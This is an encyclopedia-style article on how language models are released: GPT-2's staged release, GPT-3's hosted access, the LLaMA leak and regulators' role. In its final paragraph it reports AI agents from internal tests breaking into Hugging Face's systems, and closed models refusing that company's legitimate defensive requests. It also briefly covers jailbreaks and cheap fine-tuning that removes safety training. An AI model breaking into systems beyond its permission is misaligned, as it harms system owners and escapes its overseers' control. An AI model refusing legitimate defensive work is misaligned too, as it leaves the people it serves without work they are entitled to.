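# Governing the release of increasingly capable language models: staged release and developers' accountability to regulators

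## Ways of releasing a language model

Staged release is the practice of making an AI model available in steps, with time between them to study the effects. The term dates from 2019, when the American company OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 this way. Developers have since released far more capable models in other ways. Some were available only to a few chosen companies, some to anyone with an account, and some as files anyone could download. The developer usually decides how to release a model, but governments have gradually begun to ask for information about that choice, run their own tests and, in 2026, intervene in particular releases. People still disagree about how far developers should have to answer to regulators for a release, and whether they should do so before or after it.

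### Models, weights and unplanned abilities

A language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what comes next. The developer runs an enormous quantity of text through a network of simple processing units, and an algorithm, rather than a programmer, adjusts the strength of the connections between them whenever a prediction is wrong. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, explains that these connection strengths are the model's weights. Anyone with a copy of the weights and the computers to run them can use and alter the model. Copying the weights costs almost nothing, even for a leading model that cost hundreds of millions of dollars to build.

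Developers keep building larger models because the overall improvement in performance is predictable. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues, 2022) describes how a model's average error in predicting text falls along a smooth curve as its size, training data and computing power increase together. Particular abilities do not follow this curve. Versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 with fewer than 6 billion weights got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. Accuracy rose to 8% in a version with 13 billion weights and 80% in the full model, which had 175 billion. A dangerous ability could appear in the same way, after being absent from every smaller model the developer had tested.

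*On the Unexpected Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023) discusses the objection that some of these jumps in ability may come from the choice of metric. A test that gives credit only for a completely correct sum will show a sudden jump where one that gives partial credit would show gradual improvement. This objection casts more doubt on whether abilities appear suddenly than on whether they surprise developers, who may still not know which skills to measure. Claude Mythos Preview is a recent example. The American company Anthropic held this model back from general release in April 2026 because of its skill at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks, and the skill grew out of training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work.

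### What the developer can still do afterwards

*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) replaces the common division between "open" and "closed" release with six levels of access: fully closed, gradual or staged, hosted, through a programming interface, downloadable, and fully open. As access becomes more open, outsiders can audit and study a system better, but the developer has less control over misuse. Staged release does not quite fit the list because it describes movement between levels. Four levels are enough for most purposes, and they differ in what the developer can monitor, change or withdraw once the model is in use.

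A developer that keeps a model for internal use retains every form of control, and the public may not know that the model exists. Internal use still carries risk. Companies often use their most advanced systems internally first, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that outsiders know far less about how companies decide on internal use than about public releases.

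Restricted release gives the model only to selected organisations. If the model stays on the developer's or a cloud provider's servers, the developer can log what each partner does, change the safeguards and cut a partner off. If partners receive the weights, the developer has to rely on their discretion, because any of them can pass the file on. Solaiman gives the example of Stable Diffusion, an image generator. Its developer, Stability AI, meant to offer hosted access before publishing the weights, but they leaked after 12 days.

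Hosted access opens the model to customers or the general public through a chat page or an API, an interface through which other software sends it requests. The developer can watch for suspicious use, limit the number of requests, update filters for everybody at once, close accounts or shut the model down. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model by training it further on their own examples. Researchers have used a fine-tuning interface to strip a closed model's protections. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) reviews that work and adds that the provider can at least detect such an attack and revoke the access.

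With an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone may download, the developer has none of these powers over the copies. It can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it. Websites that host models can take a file down, which hinders casual users but does little to stop determined ones. Copies are also cheap to alter. Toh and Jain cite an experiment in which researchers undid the safety training of Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B for less than $200 of computing. A developer's tests of the original are therefore weak evidence of how versions made by others will behave. But open weights also let people adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect, keep sensitive data on their own machines and examine the model without anyone's permission. A fully open release also includes the training data and code.

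In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) treats the publication of weights as the critical boundary on the spectrum of release options. That boundary correctly separates releases that can be reversed from those that cannot, but it is a poor guide to how many people can use a model. Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) calculated in *Beyond Release* that running Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on one's own hardware took at least eight specialised processors, which cost about $200,000, not including servers. By contrast, people with no technical skill, including malicious ones, can use a closed model through a free chat page.

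### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) makes the main theoretical case for keeping capable models on the developer's servers. Shevlane observes that a model is both information, in a file that people can copy, and a tool that they can use. Earlier debate was about which information a developer should publish. Shevlane argues that this question has no satisfactory answer for technology with both good and bad uses, because a user who knows enough to do good with it also knows enough to do harm. Microsoft researchers ran into this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot whose replies were often offensive. They published the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. Users then either could not use it at all or found substitute code online and could use it fully.

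Structured access lets people use a model without giving them the information needed to modify or reproduce it. It needs two sets of controls. Use controls govern who may use the model and for what. To prevent medical diagnosis, for instance, a developer could remove medical text from the training data or, more simply, vet users and turn away those who intend to diagnose. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from altering or rebuilding the model to avoid those limits. Shevlane considers both sets of controls possible in software that runs on a user's own machine, but much easier in the cloud, where the developer can also restrict a capability that later turns out to be harmful.

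Critics can fairly object that this concentrates power in the companies that hold the models. Shevlane replies that publishing a model lets each recipient use it freely but gives nobody a say in common rules for its use. Governments or independent bodies could set the terms of access instead. The reply is sound, but it depends on institutions that barely existed in 2022. Where they are missing, the company decides who gets access, and its commercial interests may influence that decision.

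### Staging by size, by group and by function

A developer can stage a release by model size, publishing a small version first and larger ones later. This method is simple but crude because smaller models are worse at everything, as Shevlane notes, so it withholds useful and harmful abilities alike. The GPT-3 arithmetic figures suggest that a developer may watch a small model for months and learn nothing about a skill that only the large one has. If the developer publishes weights at each step, it cannot withdraw the versions already released, though it can cancel later ones.

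Staging by group means releasing a model first to a few testers or partners, then to progressively larger groups. Early users may find faults in the model before the public encounters them, and may also use their early access to prepare for wider release. Anthropic's stated purpose for restricting access to Claude Mythos Preview is to let maintainers of important software repair flaws before attackers obtain similar models (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). The drawback is that somebody has to choose the group, and everyone else must wait.

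A release staged by function gives everyone the same model but blocks certain uses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 describes two products with identical weights. Fable 5, for general use, has classifiers (programs that sort requests by topic) that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. A small number of vetted partners get Mythos 5, which has the relevant blocks removed, so the release is staged by both function and group. Staging by function is effective only if the blocks are hard to bypass. Ganguli and colleagues describe AI Dungeon, a fantasy game built on GPT-3, whose players learned to steer the model onto any subject they liked.

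Developers have no standard for how long to wait between stages. Solaiman estimates that serious research on social effects takes weeks, months or sometimes years. The *International AI Safety Report* puts the best open-weight models less than a year behind the best closed ones, so if a developer waits for thorough evidence, someone else may already have published an equivalent model.

### What a release decision has to weigh

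Arguments over a release mostly concern what the model can do, what its safeguards prevent, what rival models already offer and who benefits from access. Developers test a model's abilities before release using automated question sets, experts who probe for dangerous behaviour, and trials that compare people working with and without the model. Zhang quotes David Krueger, a professor of machine learning, who told Canadian legislators in February 2026 that such tests can reveal danger but cannot establish safety. This problem is greatest for frontier models, which are among the most capable of their time, because they have the shortest track records.

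Safeguards include training a model to refuse harmful requests, filters, monitoring, and account checks. Users get past them with jailbreaks, which are prompts that draw out help the model should refuse. A universal jailbreak works across a wide range of harmful tasks. Ziosi and colleagues cite a public competition that collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from seven developers. An imperfect safeguard can still be worth having on a hosted model, because the developer can repair it and spot people who keep trying to get past it.

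Comparing a model with its rivals is a way to assess marginal risk, the danger that a release adds to what existing models and other technologies already make possible. Zhang reports that before OpenAI published the weights of gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, it found that the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model on a test of practical biological knowledge. Open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot AI did about as well. Such parity is the usual argument for releasing a model, although OpenAI still concluded that its release could add some capability. A known flaw in this reasoning is that if each developer compares its model with the last release, a series of small, acceptable steps can add up to a large increase in risk.

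A language model that can find software flaws helps both the engineers who fix them and the attackers who exploit them. Attackers have the advantage because they need only one flaw, while engineers must fix them all. Wide access to a model also spreads commercial and scientific benefits that would otherwise stay with a few rich companies.

Many developers now set out in advance how they will make release decisions. A safety framework is a written policy on which test results require which safeguards and who approves a release. A system card, usually published at release, reports one model's tests, risks and safeguards. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) recommends that developers set concrete, testable criteria for publishing weights and defer publication if a model fails them. Zhang observes that it is unclear whether a company would keep to such a policy under competitive pressure.

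### Accountability and the types of rule

Bovens (2006), in *Analysing and Assessing Public Accountability*, a study of European government, describes accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, such as a parliament, a court or an audit office. The actor must explain and justify its conduct, the forum can question and judge it, and consequences may follow. For a developer this comes to three separate things:

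- a duty to inform, for example by handing over test results or reporting an incident;
- a duty to justify, by giving reasons why the remaining risk was acceptable and answering questions about them;
- exposure to a sanction, such as a fine or an order to withdraw the model.

A developer can be subject to any one of these without the others. Bovens regards transparency as a means to accountability, not a part of it. On that view, a company that voluntarily publishes a 300-page system card has informed the public but is not yet accountable to anyone. Some developers have begun to write safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. These come closer to justification, but Ziosi and colleagues warn that they suit mature technologies and may give false comfort about risks that nobody has thought of.

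Three public bodies recur as possible forums. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department and called the US AI Safety Institute until June 2025, tests models under agreements with their developers. The United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, has tracked models' skill at cyberattacks since 2023, according to its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises how developers of general-purpose models comply with the EU's AI Act.

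What such a body can do depends on whether the developer has made a voluntary commitment, which no law requires, or is subject to a binding rule backed by a penalty or an order.

| Type of rule | What it involves | Who decides on release | When outsiders come in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | The developer promises tests, safeguards or access for outside testers | The developer | Whenever the developer invites them |
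| Disclosure duty | The law requires the developer to publish or file certain information | The developer | Around release, and after incidents |
| Audit | An outside examiner checks the model or the developer's procedures | The developer, unless a law makes release depend on the result | Before or after release |
| Licensing | The model may not go out until an authority permits it | The authority | Before release |
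| Recall | An authority orders the developer to restrict or withdraw a model | The developer at first, then the authority | After release |

Toh and Jain compare who might classify a model. Developers can classify their own models quickly, but nobody verifies the result. Legal thresholds carry authority but are slow and coarse. Toh and Jain prefer an independent body that certifies models against published evidence. The form of release also limits which rules can work. A recall order can end access to a hosted model within hours. If the weights have been published, the order can reach the developer and the hosting sites but not the copies on private machines, so any rule meant to keep such a model out of circulation has to take effect before the first download.

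## GPT-2: staged release of the weights

OpenAI announced GPT-2 on 14 February 2019 and said in the same post that it would not publish the full model. GPT-2 had 1.5 billion weights, more than ten times as many as the company's previous language model, and OpenAI had trained it on the text of 8 million web pages. Its novelty was that, given an opening line, it could continue for a page or more in a matching style, inventing names and details that fitted the story. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) reports that about half of the samples were reasonable when the subject was common in the training data, such as Brexit. The model often did badly on technical subjects, and it sometimes wrote about fires burning under water.

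OpenAI first released a technical paper, code for generating text and the smallest version of GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. It withheld the dataset, the training code and three larger versions. It published the larger versions over the next nine months.

| Date in 2019 | Weights in the model | What else OpenAI did at that step |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | Published the technical paper |
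| May | 355 million | Published sample outputs from all four sizes and began sharing the two largest models with partners |
| August | 774 million | Reported on the first six months and published a model contract for sharing unreleased models |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | Published a detector for GPT-2's text |

OpenAI's early posts give the three smaller sizes as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters, so accounts of the release differ on these figures.

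### Why OpenAI waited

OpenAI feared that people would use GPT-2 to write misleading news articles, impersonate others online, flood social media with fake or abusive posts, and automate spam and phishing, though it had no actual incident to cite. It called its decision to withhold the weights an experiment and admitted that it was not sure the decision was right. It expected that some other researchers could build the same model, but hoped that withholding the weights would limit how many did so at first and give the field time to discuss what such systems might do.

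OpenAI had more reasons for staging the release of GPT-2 than its announcement suggested. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with AI researchers, describes staff trying out the model during 2018 and wondering whether they had built "deep fakes for text". Some people urged OpenAI not to release it before the American midterm elections that November. A senior member of the company told Shevlane that the decision was also symbolic. Researchers normally published everything, and this person thought the habit would take years to change, so the change had to start while the stakes still looked laughably low. In January 2019, Google researchers listed writing long, realistic articles among the exciting uses of a similar system. OpenAI's staff wanted to raise the dangers before someone else released such a model in the usual way.

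OpenAI therefore aimed both to limit harm from GPT-2 and to rehearse for more dangerous models. If GPT-2 turned out to be harmless, the first aim would look foolish, but the second would still make sense. In much of the argument that followed, people had different aims in mind.

In its February post, OpenAI promised only to discuss its strategy again in six months. It announced the plan for staged release in May. Between steps, people were to study the models' properties, debate their social effects and assess the effects of each release. OpenAI weighed several factors in deciding on the 355-million-parameter version, without setting a threshold for any of them. It considered how easily users could get coherent text from the model, how much human help that took, how soon others would publish something similar, what uses it had seen or could infer, and how much demand there was for beneficial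 uses.

Four outside groups also got access to the larger models before the public did. Cornell University studied whether readers believed the models' text, and a centre on extremism at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies examined how useful it could be to terrorists. The University of Oregon looked for biases, and the University of Texas at Austin tested whether detectors could still identify the model's output after someone trained it further on specialised text. OpenAI approved the projects, and its licence barred the partners from using the models for anything else or passing them on.

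### What the studies could show about the next size

In August OpenAI reported early results from Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of the Cornell project. In one group of readers, 72% judged GPT-2's articles credible, compared with 83% for real articles from the *New York Times*. A person had generated the samples and chosen which ones to show, as a propagandist might. The figure therefore reflects what a person and the model can do together, and is much weaker evidence about unattended production in bulk, which was a large part of the original worry.

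For the last step, the Cornell team asked people to score text from three of the sizes for credibility out of 10. The 355-million version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91. OpenAI said that the small size of the final gain made it more inclined to publish. Each increase roughly doubled the number of weights, yet the first raised the score by 0.65 and the second by only 0.19. Extrapolating from the first gain would have overestimated the second, so it helped that the team could test the full model directly. But the comparison has a weakness that later judgements of marginal risk share. It favoured release partly because OpenAI had already published the 774-million version, which made the full model look like a small addition but had no bearing on its safety.

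The results on detection were less reassuring. OpenAI trained a classifier on GPT-2's output and human-written web pages, and it detected about 95% of the full model's text. In August the company had estimated that a detector in real use would need to be right 99.9% to 99.99% of the time. To see why, suppose that 100 of every 10,000 posts on a website are machine-written, and that a detector judges 95% of both kinds correctly. It will flag 95 machine-written posts and 495 written by people, so more than four in five accusations will be false. At 99.9% accuracy, it would wrongly flag about ten posts written by people.

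OpenAI's detection work found that text from larger versions of GPT-2 was harder to classify, and OpenAI expected the trend to continue. It also found that a detector trained on a larger model's output was more accurate and less affected by variation, which became an argument for publishing the full model. OpenAI acknowledged that this openness also helped attackers, because anyone could now practise evading the detector.

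The Middlebury researchers tested whether extremists could adapt GPT-2. They fine-tuned it on writing from four ideological positions (white supremacy, Marxism, jihadist Islamism and anarchism) and generated synthetic propaganda for each. Automatic detectors were not very accurate on this material, though they could give an expert reasonable grounds for suspicion. The experiment showed that someone with the weights could misuse the model this way, but not whether extremist groups would bother when they could write their own propaganda, or how much more useful the next larger version would be to them.

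OpenAI also monitored for misuse. By November it had seen people discuss using GPT-2 for spam and phishing, but had found no code or instructions for misuse and no instances of it, and it reported "no strong evidence of misuse so far". Of the four lines of evidence, this was the only one that depended on the public release of smaller versions. It was also the weakest, because OpenAI could not see what people did with downloaded weights, and a careful propagandist would not discuss their work on a public forum. OpenAI acknowledged that it could not know of every threat, and thought misuse would become more likely as text generators grew more reliable. The lack of strong evidence of misuse over a few months with a weaker model was therefore poor evidence about how a stronger one would be used.

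The credibility scores, the detector tests and the Middlebury study all involved giving people access to unreleased models or their output. OpenAI could have done that without publishing any weights. Releasing the weights in stages mainly gave it time to do so and let outsiders examine the smaller models.

### The objections in 2019

Many language researchers thought OpenAI was making a fuss about an ordinary advance. On a standard test of how uncertain a model is about the next word in Wikipedia articles, GPT-2 scored about 17.5, compared with the previous best of 18.3 (lower is better). Shevlane quotes a researcher who joked that this improvement of 0.8 had made the model dangerous, though average error is only a loose guide to particular abilities. Another wrote that the work was mainstream and raised a question that was harder to answer, which was what OpenAI could achieve by withholding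 something the whole field was about to build.

Critics also suspected a publicity stunt, and headlines about AI research that was "too dangerous to release" added to the suspicion. University researchers already felt that company laboratories took more than their share of the credit for advances in AI, and Shevlane points out that a laboratory can hardly warn that its model has a new and dangerous ability without also claiming an achievement. Even an honest developer faces this problem. The danger could be real even if the developer's motives are mixed, but mixed motives are a good reason to want someone else to check it.

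Critics also complained that withholding the model hindered science, because other researchers could not repeat OpenAI's results exactly without its dataset, training code and full model. Rowan Zellers, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Shevlane that the greatest danger lay in not releasing such models, because nobody could then prepare defences before an adversary built one. OpenAI responded by publishing about 250,000 samples from each model at each of several settings, and by sharing the models themselves with its partners. The samples were useful for building detectors, but they were a poor substitute for access to the model for anyone who wanted to probe it. OpenAI had only four partner groups, so most researchers had to wait for the next public release.

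Commentators disagreed about whether OpenAI should release the full model. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), posted on the website of the teaching and research group fast.ai the day after the announcement, set out a case for release because that side had received little careful thought, but did not say whether OpenAI had been wrong. In the online magazine The Gradient, *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* urged publication, while *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company. The second essay rejected a popular comparison with Photoshop, which had made fake pictures easy without ruining society, on the grounds that fakes had never been so easy to produce and people had never relied so heavily on social media for the truth.

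OpenAI largely agreed with its critics that evidence of danger was lacking. It defended the staged release on the grounds that researchers needed practice in handling a risky model before they had one whose risks were beyond dispute. That is a reasonable argument for a trial, but a weak one for keeping a particular model from researchers for nine months. To justify the delay, OpenAI needed the other argument, that waiting reduced harm.

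### How replication undercut the delay

Waiting could protect the public only until someone else released an equivalent model. Zellers and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, built one in under two months. They trained their model, Grover, to write fake news so that they could study how to detect it, and readers found its propaganda more trustworthy than human-written propaganda. When they announced Grover in late May, they held back the largest versions, as OpenAI had, but published the training code and sent the weights to researchers who asked by email. Zellers checked applicants by searching for their names on the web.

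In June Connor Leahy, an undergraduate at the Technical University of Munich, announced that he had built a copy of GPT-2 with 1.5 billion weights and would publish it on 1 July unless somebody convinced him not to. According to *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, he had taught himself machine learning in his spare time. The project took him about 200 hours and 600 to 800 euros of his own money. Google's cloud division gave him free computing that he later valued at around $43,000.

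OpenAI's policy staff called Leahy and explained the dangers of disinformation in more detail than they had in public, but he was still inclined to publish. Then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that studies how to control very advanced AI, told him that GPT-2 itself would probably do little harm. The researcher argued that the important question was whether a laboratory could take its time over a model without facing ridicule or pressure from rivals. Leahy changed his mind and kept the weights private. OpenAI's policy had depended on one student's judgement for a few days, although his copy turned out to be much worse than the original.

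On 22 August, soon after OpenAI released its 774-million-weight version, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen published the first full public equivalent, with 1.5 billion weights. They were master's students at Brown University with no experience in language modelling. *OpenGPT-2*, by Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues, describes how they adapted Grover's code and rebuilt the training data by collecting web pages that Reddit users had recommended, as OpenAI had done. They estimate that training used about $50,000 of cloud computing, which Google again supplied free. On standard tests, their model scored between OpenAI's largest and second-largest versions.

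The students argued that delaying release depended on the model being hard to copy, and that they had just shown it was not. They also thought that large models were the best tool for spotting machine-written text, so publishing one would help defenders. They had tried to reach GPT-2's developers with technical questions but got no answer, and they did not consult OpenAI's policy staff about publishing. Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students* (2023) reported that people were still downloading their reconstruction of the withheld dataset nearly 500,000 times a month.

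In September the software company Salesforce published CTRL, a slightly larger model that was easier to steer towards a chosen style or subject. By then, anyone who wanted to misuse GPT-2 had several alternatives. Shevlane estimates that OpenAI delayed such a person's access to a comparable model by about four to seven months. OpenAI still held back its own weights for nearly eleven weeks after the Brown release. This left more time for research, but could hardly have stopped anyone willing to use another model. A senior member of OpenAI admitted to Shevlane that the spread of similar models had contributed to the final release. OpenAI's post announcing that release said the company had also kept to its plan because it wanted to show other developers a complete staged release.

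The delay would have been shorter if more developers had refused to cooperate. By August, OpenAI had spoken to more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, none of which had yet published a full-sized copy. Hugging Face, a company committed to open-source AI, promised not to release larger versions than OpenAI had. The Israeli company AI21 Labs thought people were overstating the risk of fake news but followed OpenAI's lead. The chipmaker NVIDIA trained a model with 8.3 billion weights and published the code but withheld the weights, apparently to avoid bad press.

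Shevlane attributes much of this restraint to the way companies work. They review papers before publication, employ people to assess risk and care about their reputation, whereas a university has little power to stop a researcher from publishing. This explanation seems right but incomplete, since Salesforce also had managers and a reputation. The norm of restraint also did not bind the part of the industry that sells the equipment. Google gave outsiders the computing power to copy GPT-2, partly to show off its own chips, and asked the Brown students to release their model quietly.

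In March, OpenAI and the Partnership on AI, a non-profit forum of companies and civil society groups, held a dinner to discuss whether laboratories should check research for malicious uses before publishing it. The guests did not agree.

### OpenAI as its own judge

No regulator had any part in the release. In February OpenAI urged governments to monitor the spread of AI and measure its progress, and in June it testified in Congress about synthetic media, but no authority could demand the company's test results or make it delay a release. OpenAI chose the model sizes, release dates, partners and their projects, and decided what the findings meant. It met part of Bovens's definition of accountability by informing the public fairly fully and giving reasons for its choices, but nobody was in a position to judge those reasons and impose a consequence.

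*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*, a long survey from 2021, recommends audits during a staged release as a partial remedy, with a neutral board or federal auditors choosing who gets early access. A researcher who depends on the developer for access may hesitate to publish unflattering results, and a board would remove that pressure. It would also bring in people the developer might not think to invite. But the board would not by itself have power over the next stage of the release, so the developer could listen to every auditor and still release on schedule.

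The trial showed that staged release was workable. OpenAI published a model in steps, shared unreleased versions with outsiders under contract, and within months had results relevant to its next decision. Some competitors voluntarily held back their own models. Solaiman notes that some people still recommended staged release even though it had started a debate.

The trial never tested a decision to stop. In August OpenAI had said that a partner's finding, or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, might change its plans for the full model. It did not say how serious the finding would have to be, and no such finding arose. If a disinformation campaign had turned up, cancelling the last step would have achieved little, because the Brown copy was already in circulation. The lack of known misuse is also hard to interpret. The delay may have given people time to prepare, but it is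 at least as likely that GPT-2 was too unreliable to be worth misusing, or that nobody spotted those who tried.

Looking back in 2024, Jack Clark, who led OpenAI's policy team during the release, drew a comparison with financial markets, where an investor can be right about what will happen and still have little chance of timing it (quoted in Willison, 2024, *GPT-2 five years later*). The drawback of waiting too long was also clear by then, because anyone could retrain the smallest GPT-2 in 90 minutes for about $20, according to Willison (2024), in *Reproducing GPT-2 (124M) in llm.c in 90 minutes for $20*. Anthropic had a better reason to withhold Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, because it had found the dangerous skill in the model itself. For GPT-2's successor, GPT-3, OpenAI offered hosted access instead of releasing the weights in stages.

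## GPT-3 and LLaMA: hosted access and downloadable weights

OpenAI opened hosted access to GPT-3 in June 2020 and gradually loosened its limits on access over about seventeen months. In February 2023 Meta, the owner of Facebook, chose an approach between hosted access and open weights for its model LLaMA. It sent the weights only to researchers it had approved, but this restriction lasted only about a week.

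### GPT-3 behind an interface

OpenAI first opened its API as a private beta, a trial that people had to apply to join. Early users included the discussion site Reddit and the Middlebury Institute, which had already tested how extremists might use GPT-2. OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for hosting the model: sales would help fund its research, the largest versions were too expensive for most organisations to run themselves, and it could restrict or end access if people misused the model, which it could not do with published weights. The first and last reasons can conflict, since turning customers away loses revenue.

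OpenAI reviewed each application before a beta customer could launch it, asking who would use it, how risky it was and how the customer planned to deal with misuse. It paid particular attention to open-ended applications, because a program that turns any prompt into large amounts of text is easy to use for spam. Customers could reduce that risk by restricting topics, shortening the output or having a person check it. OpenAI ended access for harassment, deception and radicalisation, and for doing too little to stop misuse by an application's users.

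OpenAI ended the waiting list on 18 November 2021, crediting better safeguards, including a free content filter and monitoring for misuse (OpenAI, 2021). Developers in supported countries could now sign up and start experimenting immediately, though OpenAI still reviewed applications before they went live. It also banned some uses entirely, such as political campaigning and adult content, the latter because its systems could not reliably tell harmful material from acceptable. OpenAI had first staged access by user group and now staged it mainly by intended use.

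By hosting GPT-3, OpenAI learned things about misuse that it could not have learned from downloaded copies of GPT-2. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that the company had detected and stopped hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3. OpenAI had prepared mostly for disinformation, but it also found spam for dubious medical products and people role-playing racist fantasies. It had limited the length of GPT-3's output because earlier propagandists had written long articles. A pilot study then showed that the limits had little effect on violations, and OpenAI came to suspect that short posts were the greater danger.

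This is good evidence that a host can correct a wrong guess about risk, but weaker evidence that hosting kept misuse low, because the hundreds were only the people OpenAI caught. OpenAI admitted that it had been slow to act where it had no clear policy. In 2022 it was still only exploring whether to share statistics on incidents, so outsiders had to rely largely on OpenAI's own account.

Under this arrangement, researchers could query GPT-3 but could not examine its weights or retrain it freely. They also could not keep a fixed copy for repeating experiments, which mattered because OpenAI was constantly upgrading the system. By September 2020, OpenAI's academic programme had tens of thousands of applicants and room for very few. The company gave priority to work on fairness and representation, so it chose which questions about its own product researchers studied first. That same month, it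 licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft for use in Microsoft's products (OpenAI, 2020). Researchers got access faster once the waiting list ended, but they still did not get the weights.

### The LLaMA leak

In *Introducing LLaMA*, published on 24 February 2023, Meta presented the model as a remedy for restricted access, which it argued had kept researchers from understanding how large models work and from reducing their bias and false statements. LLaMA came in four sizes, from 7 to 65 billion weights. Meta had trained these fairly small models on a great deal of text, which made them easier for others to run and adapt. According to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*, LLaMA matched or beat GPT-3 on standard tests, although even its largest version had little more than a third as many weights.

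Meta granted access to LLaMA case by case to applicants from universities, governments, civil society and industrial laboratories, under a licence that allowed only noncommercial research. On the Friday after the announcement, someone posted a download link on 4chan, an anonymous message board, and the files spread through BitTorrent, which lets users pass pieces of a file directly to one another. Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* described this as the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

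Meta asked the code-sharing site GitHub to remove a copy of LLaMA's weights on copyright grounds. Its legal power to require this was uncertain because the law has not settled whether copyright covers weights, as RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* (2026) points out. Meta acknowledged that some people had tried to get around its approval process but told Vice that its strategy still balanced "responsibility and openness".

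### Why a leak ends staging

OpenAI could close the account of a customer who abused GPT-3, but Meta could not cut off someone who abused LLaMA once its weights were on BitTorrent. Everyone who downloads a file through BitTorrent can also supply it to others, so the file usually remains available after one link or web page is taken down. Meta could not count or recall the copies.

Meta also could not rely on safeguards inside the model. LLaMA had few, but careful safety training would not have solved the problem. Toh and Jain review experiments in which researchers undid such training with about a hundred examples, and others in which further training on harmless material weakened it by accident. People then merge the altered models, build them into other software and upload them again. After a few rounds, a user may have a model that nobody has tested and whose origin is hard to trace.

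An authority that wanted a dangerous fault corrected would also have had to find each holder of the weights separately, often in another country, because there was no longer a supplier to instruct.

LLaMA's weights spread from approved researchers to the public before those researchers had time to report much, and Meta had no later stage of release left to withhold. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who Can Say No?* that people control an irreversible decision only if they can stop it before its effects become irreversible. Meta gave up most of its control over LLaMA when it sent out the first file, a week before anyone noticed the leak.

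After the leak, Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution, a research organisation in Washington, told CyberScoop that LLaMA was still fairly closed to the general public but available to any malicious actor who looked for it. Companies that obeyed the licence went without the model.

### The senators' letter

On 6 June 2023 Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, the senior Democrat and Republican on the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law, wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg (2023). They charged that Meta appeared to have made no meaningful assessment of the risk, although it should have known that LLaMA would spread. They noted that LLaMA wrote a note in which a stranger posed as someone's son to ask for money, a request that OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT refused.

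The senators asked how many researchers Meta had approved and how it had vetted them. They also asked whether it had considered an API or a closed test environment instead, and whether it had a policy on when a model was too capable to publish. They gave Meta nine days to answer. The questions were sensible, and most would now belong in a safety framework.

The letter was less convincing about harm. Its examples of how people had actually used LLaMA were automated conversations on the dating site Tinder and a Stanford chatbot that gave wrong and troubling answers. Christopher Manning, director of Stanford's AI laboratory, told VentureBeat that LLaMA was not an unacceptable risk, because it was smaller and less capable than the leading closed models. He added that a research institute backed by the United Arab Emirates had since released a better model, Falcon, so withholding LLaMA would have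 changed little. Vipul Ved Prakash, who ran a project to reproduce LLaMA's training data and had earlier built anti-spam systems, said spammers had much cheaper methods.

Both men were probably right about LLaMA, but their arguments do not apply to a model that can do something cheaper tools cannot. The senators were asking how Meta would recognise such a model before releasing it.

Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat but repeated Meta's commitment to open science at a company meeting. In Bovens's terms, the senators were a forum that could demand reasons, but their letter attached no consequences to whether or how Meta replied. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank, nevertheless heard an unspoken "or else" in it. Meta went on to publish the weights of later Llama models openly.

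### The case for open weights

In its letter, the Senate Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law also acknowledged the case for open models, accepting that a wider community of researchers might find and fix weaknesses in them and that keeping AI expertise inside a few companies could stifle competition.

The research argument for open weights is hard to dismiss. A developer could, in principle, let outsiders study a model's internals on its own servers without releasing the weights, but GPT-3's academic programme illustrates the problem with letting the developer decide who gets access. Until someone else controls that access, many researchers will need open weights to do this work without the developer's permission.

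Open weights let an organisation keep its data private. They also make it independent of the provider, because its own copy keeps working if the provider changes or withdraws the product. In 2026, AI agents from OpenAI's internal tests broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. According to RedMonk, Hugging Face asked closed models to help it defend itself, but they refused because their safeguards did not distinguish its requests from an attacker's. Hugging Face used GLM, a Chinese open-weight model, instead.

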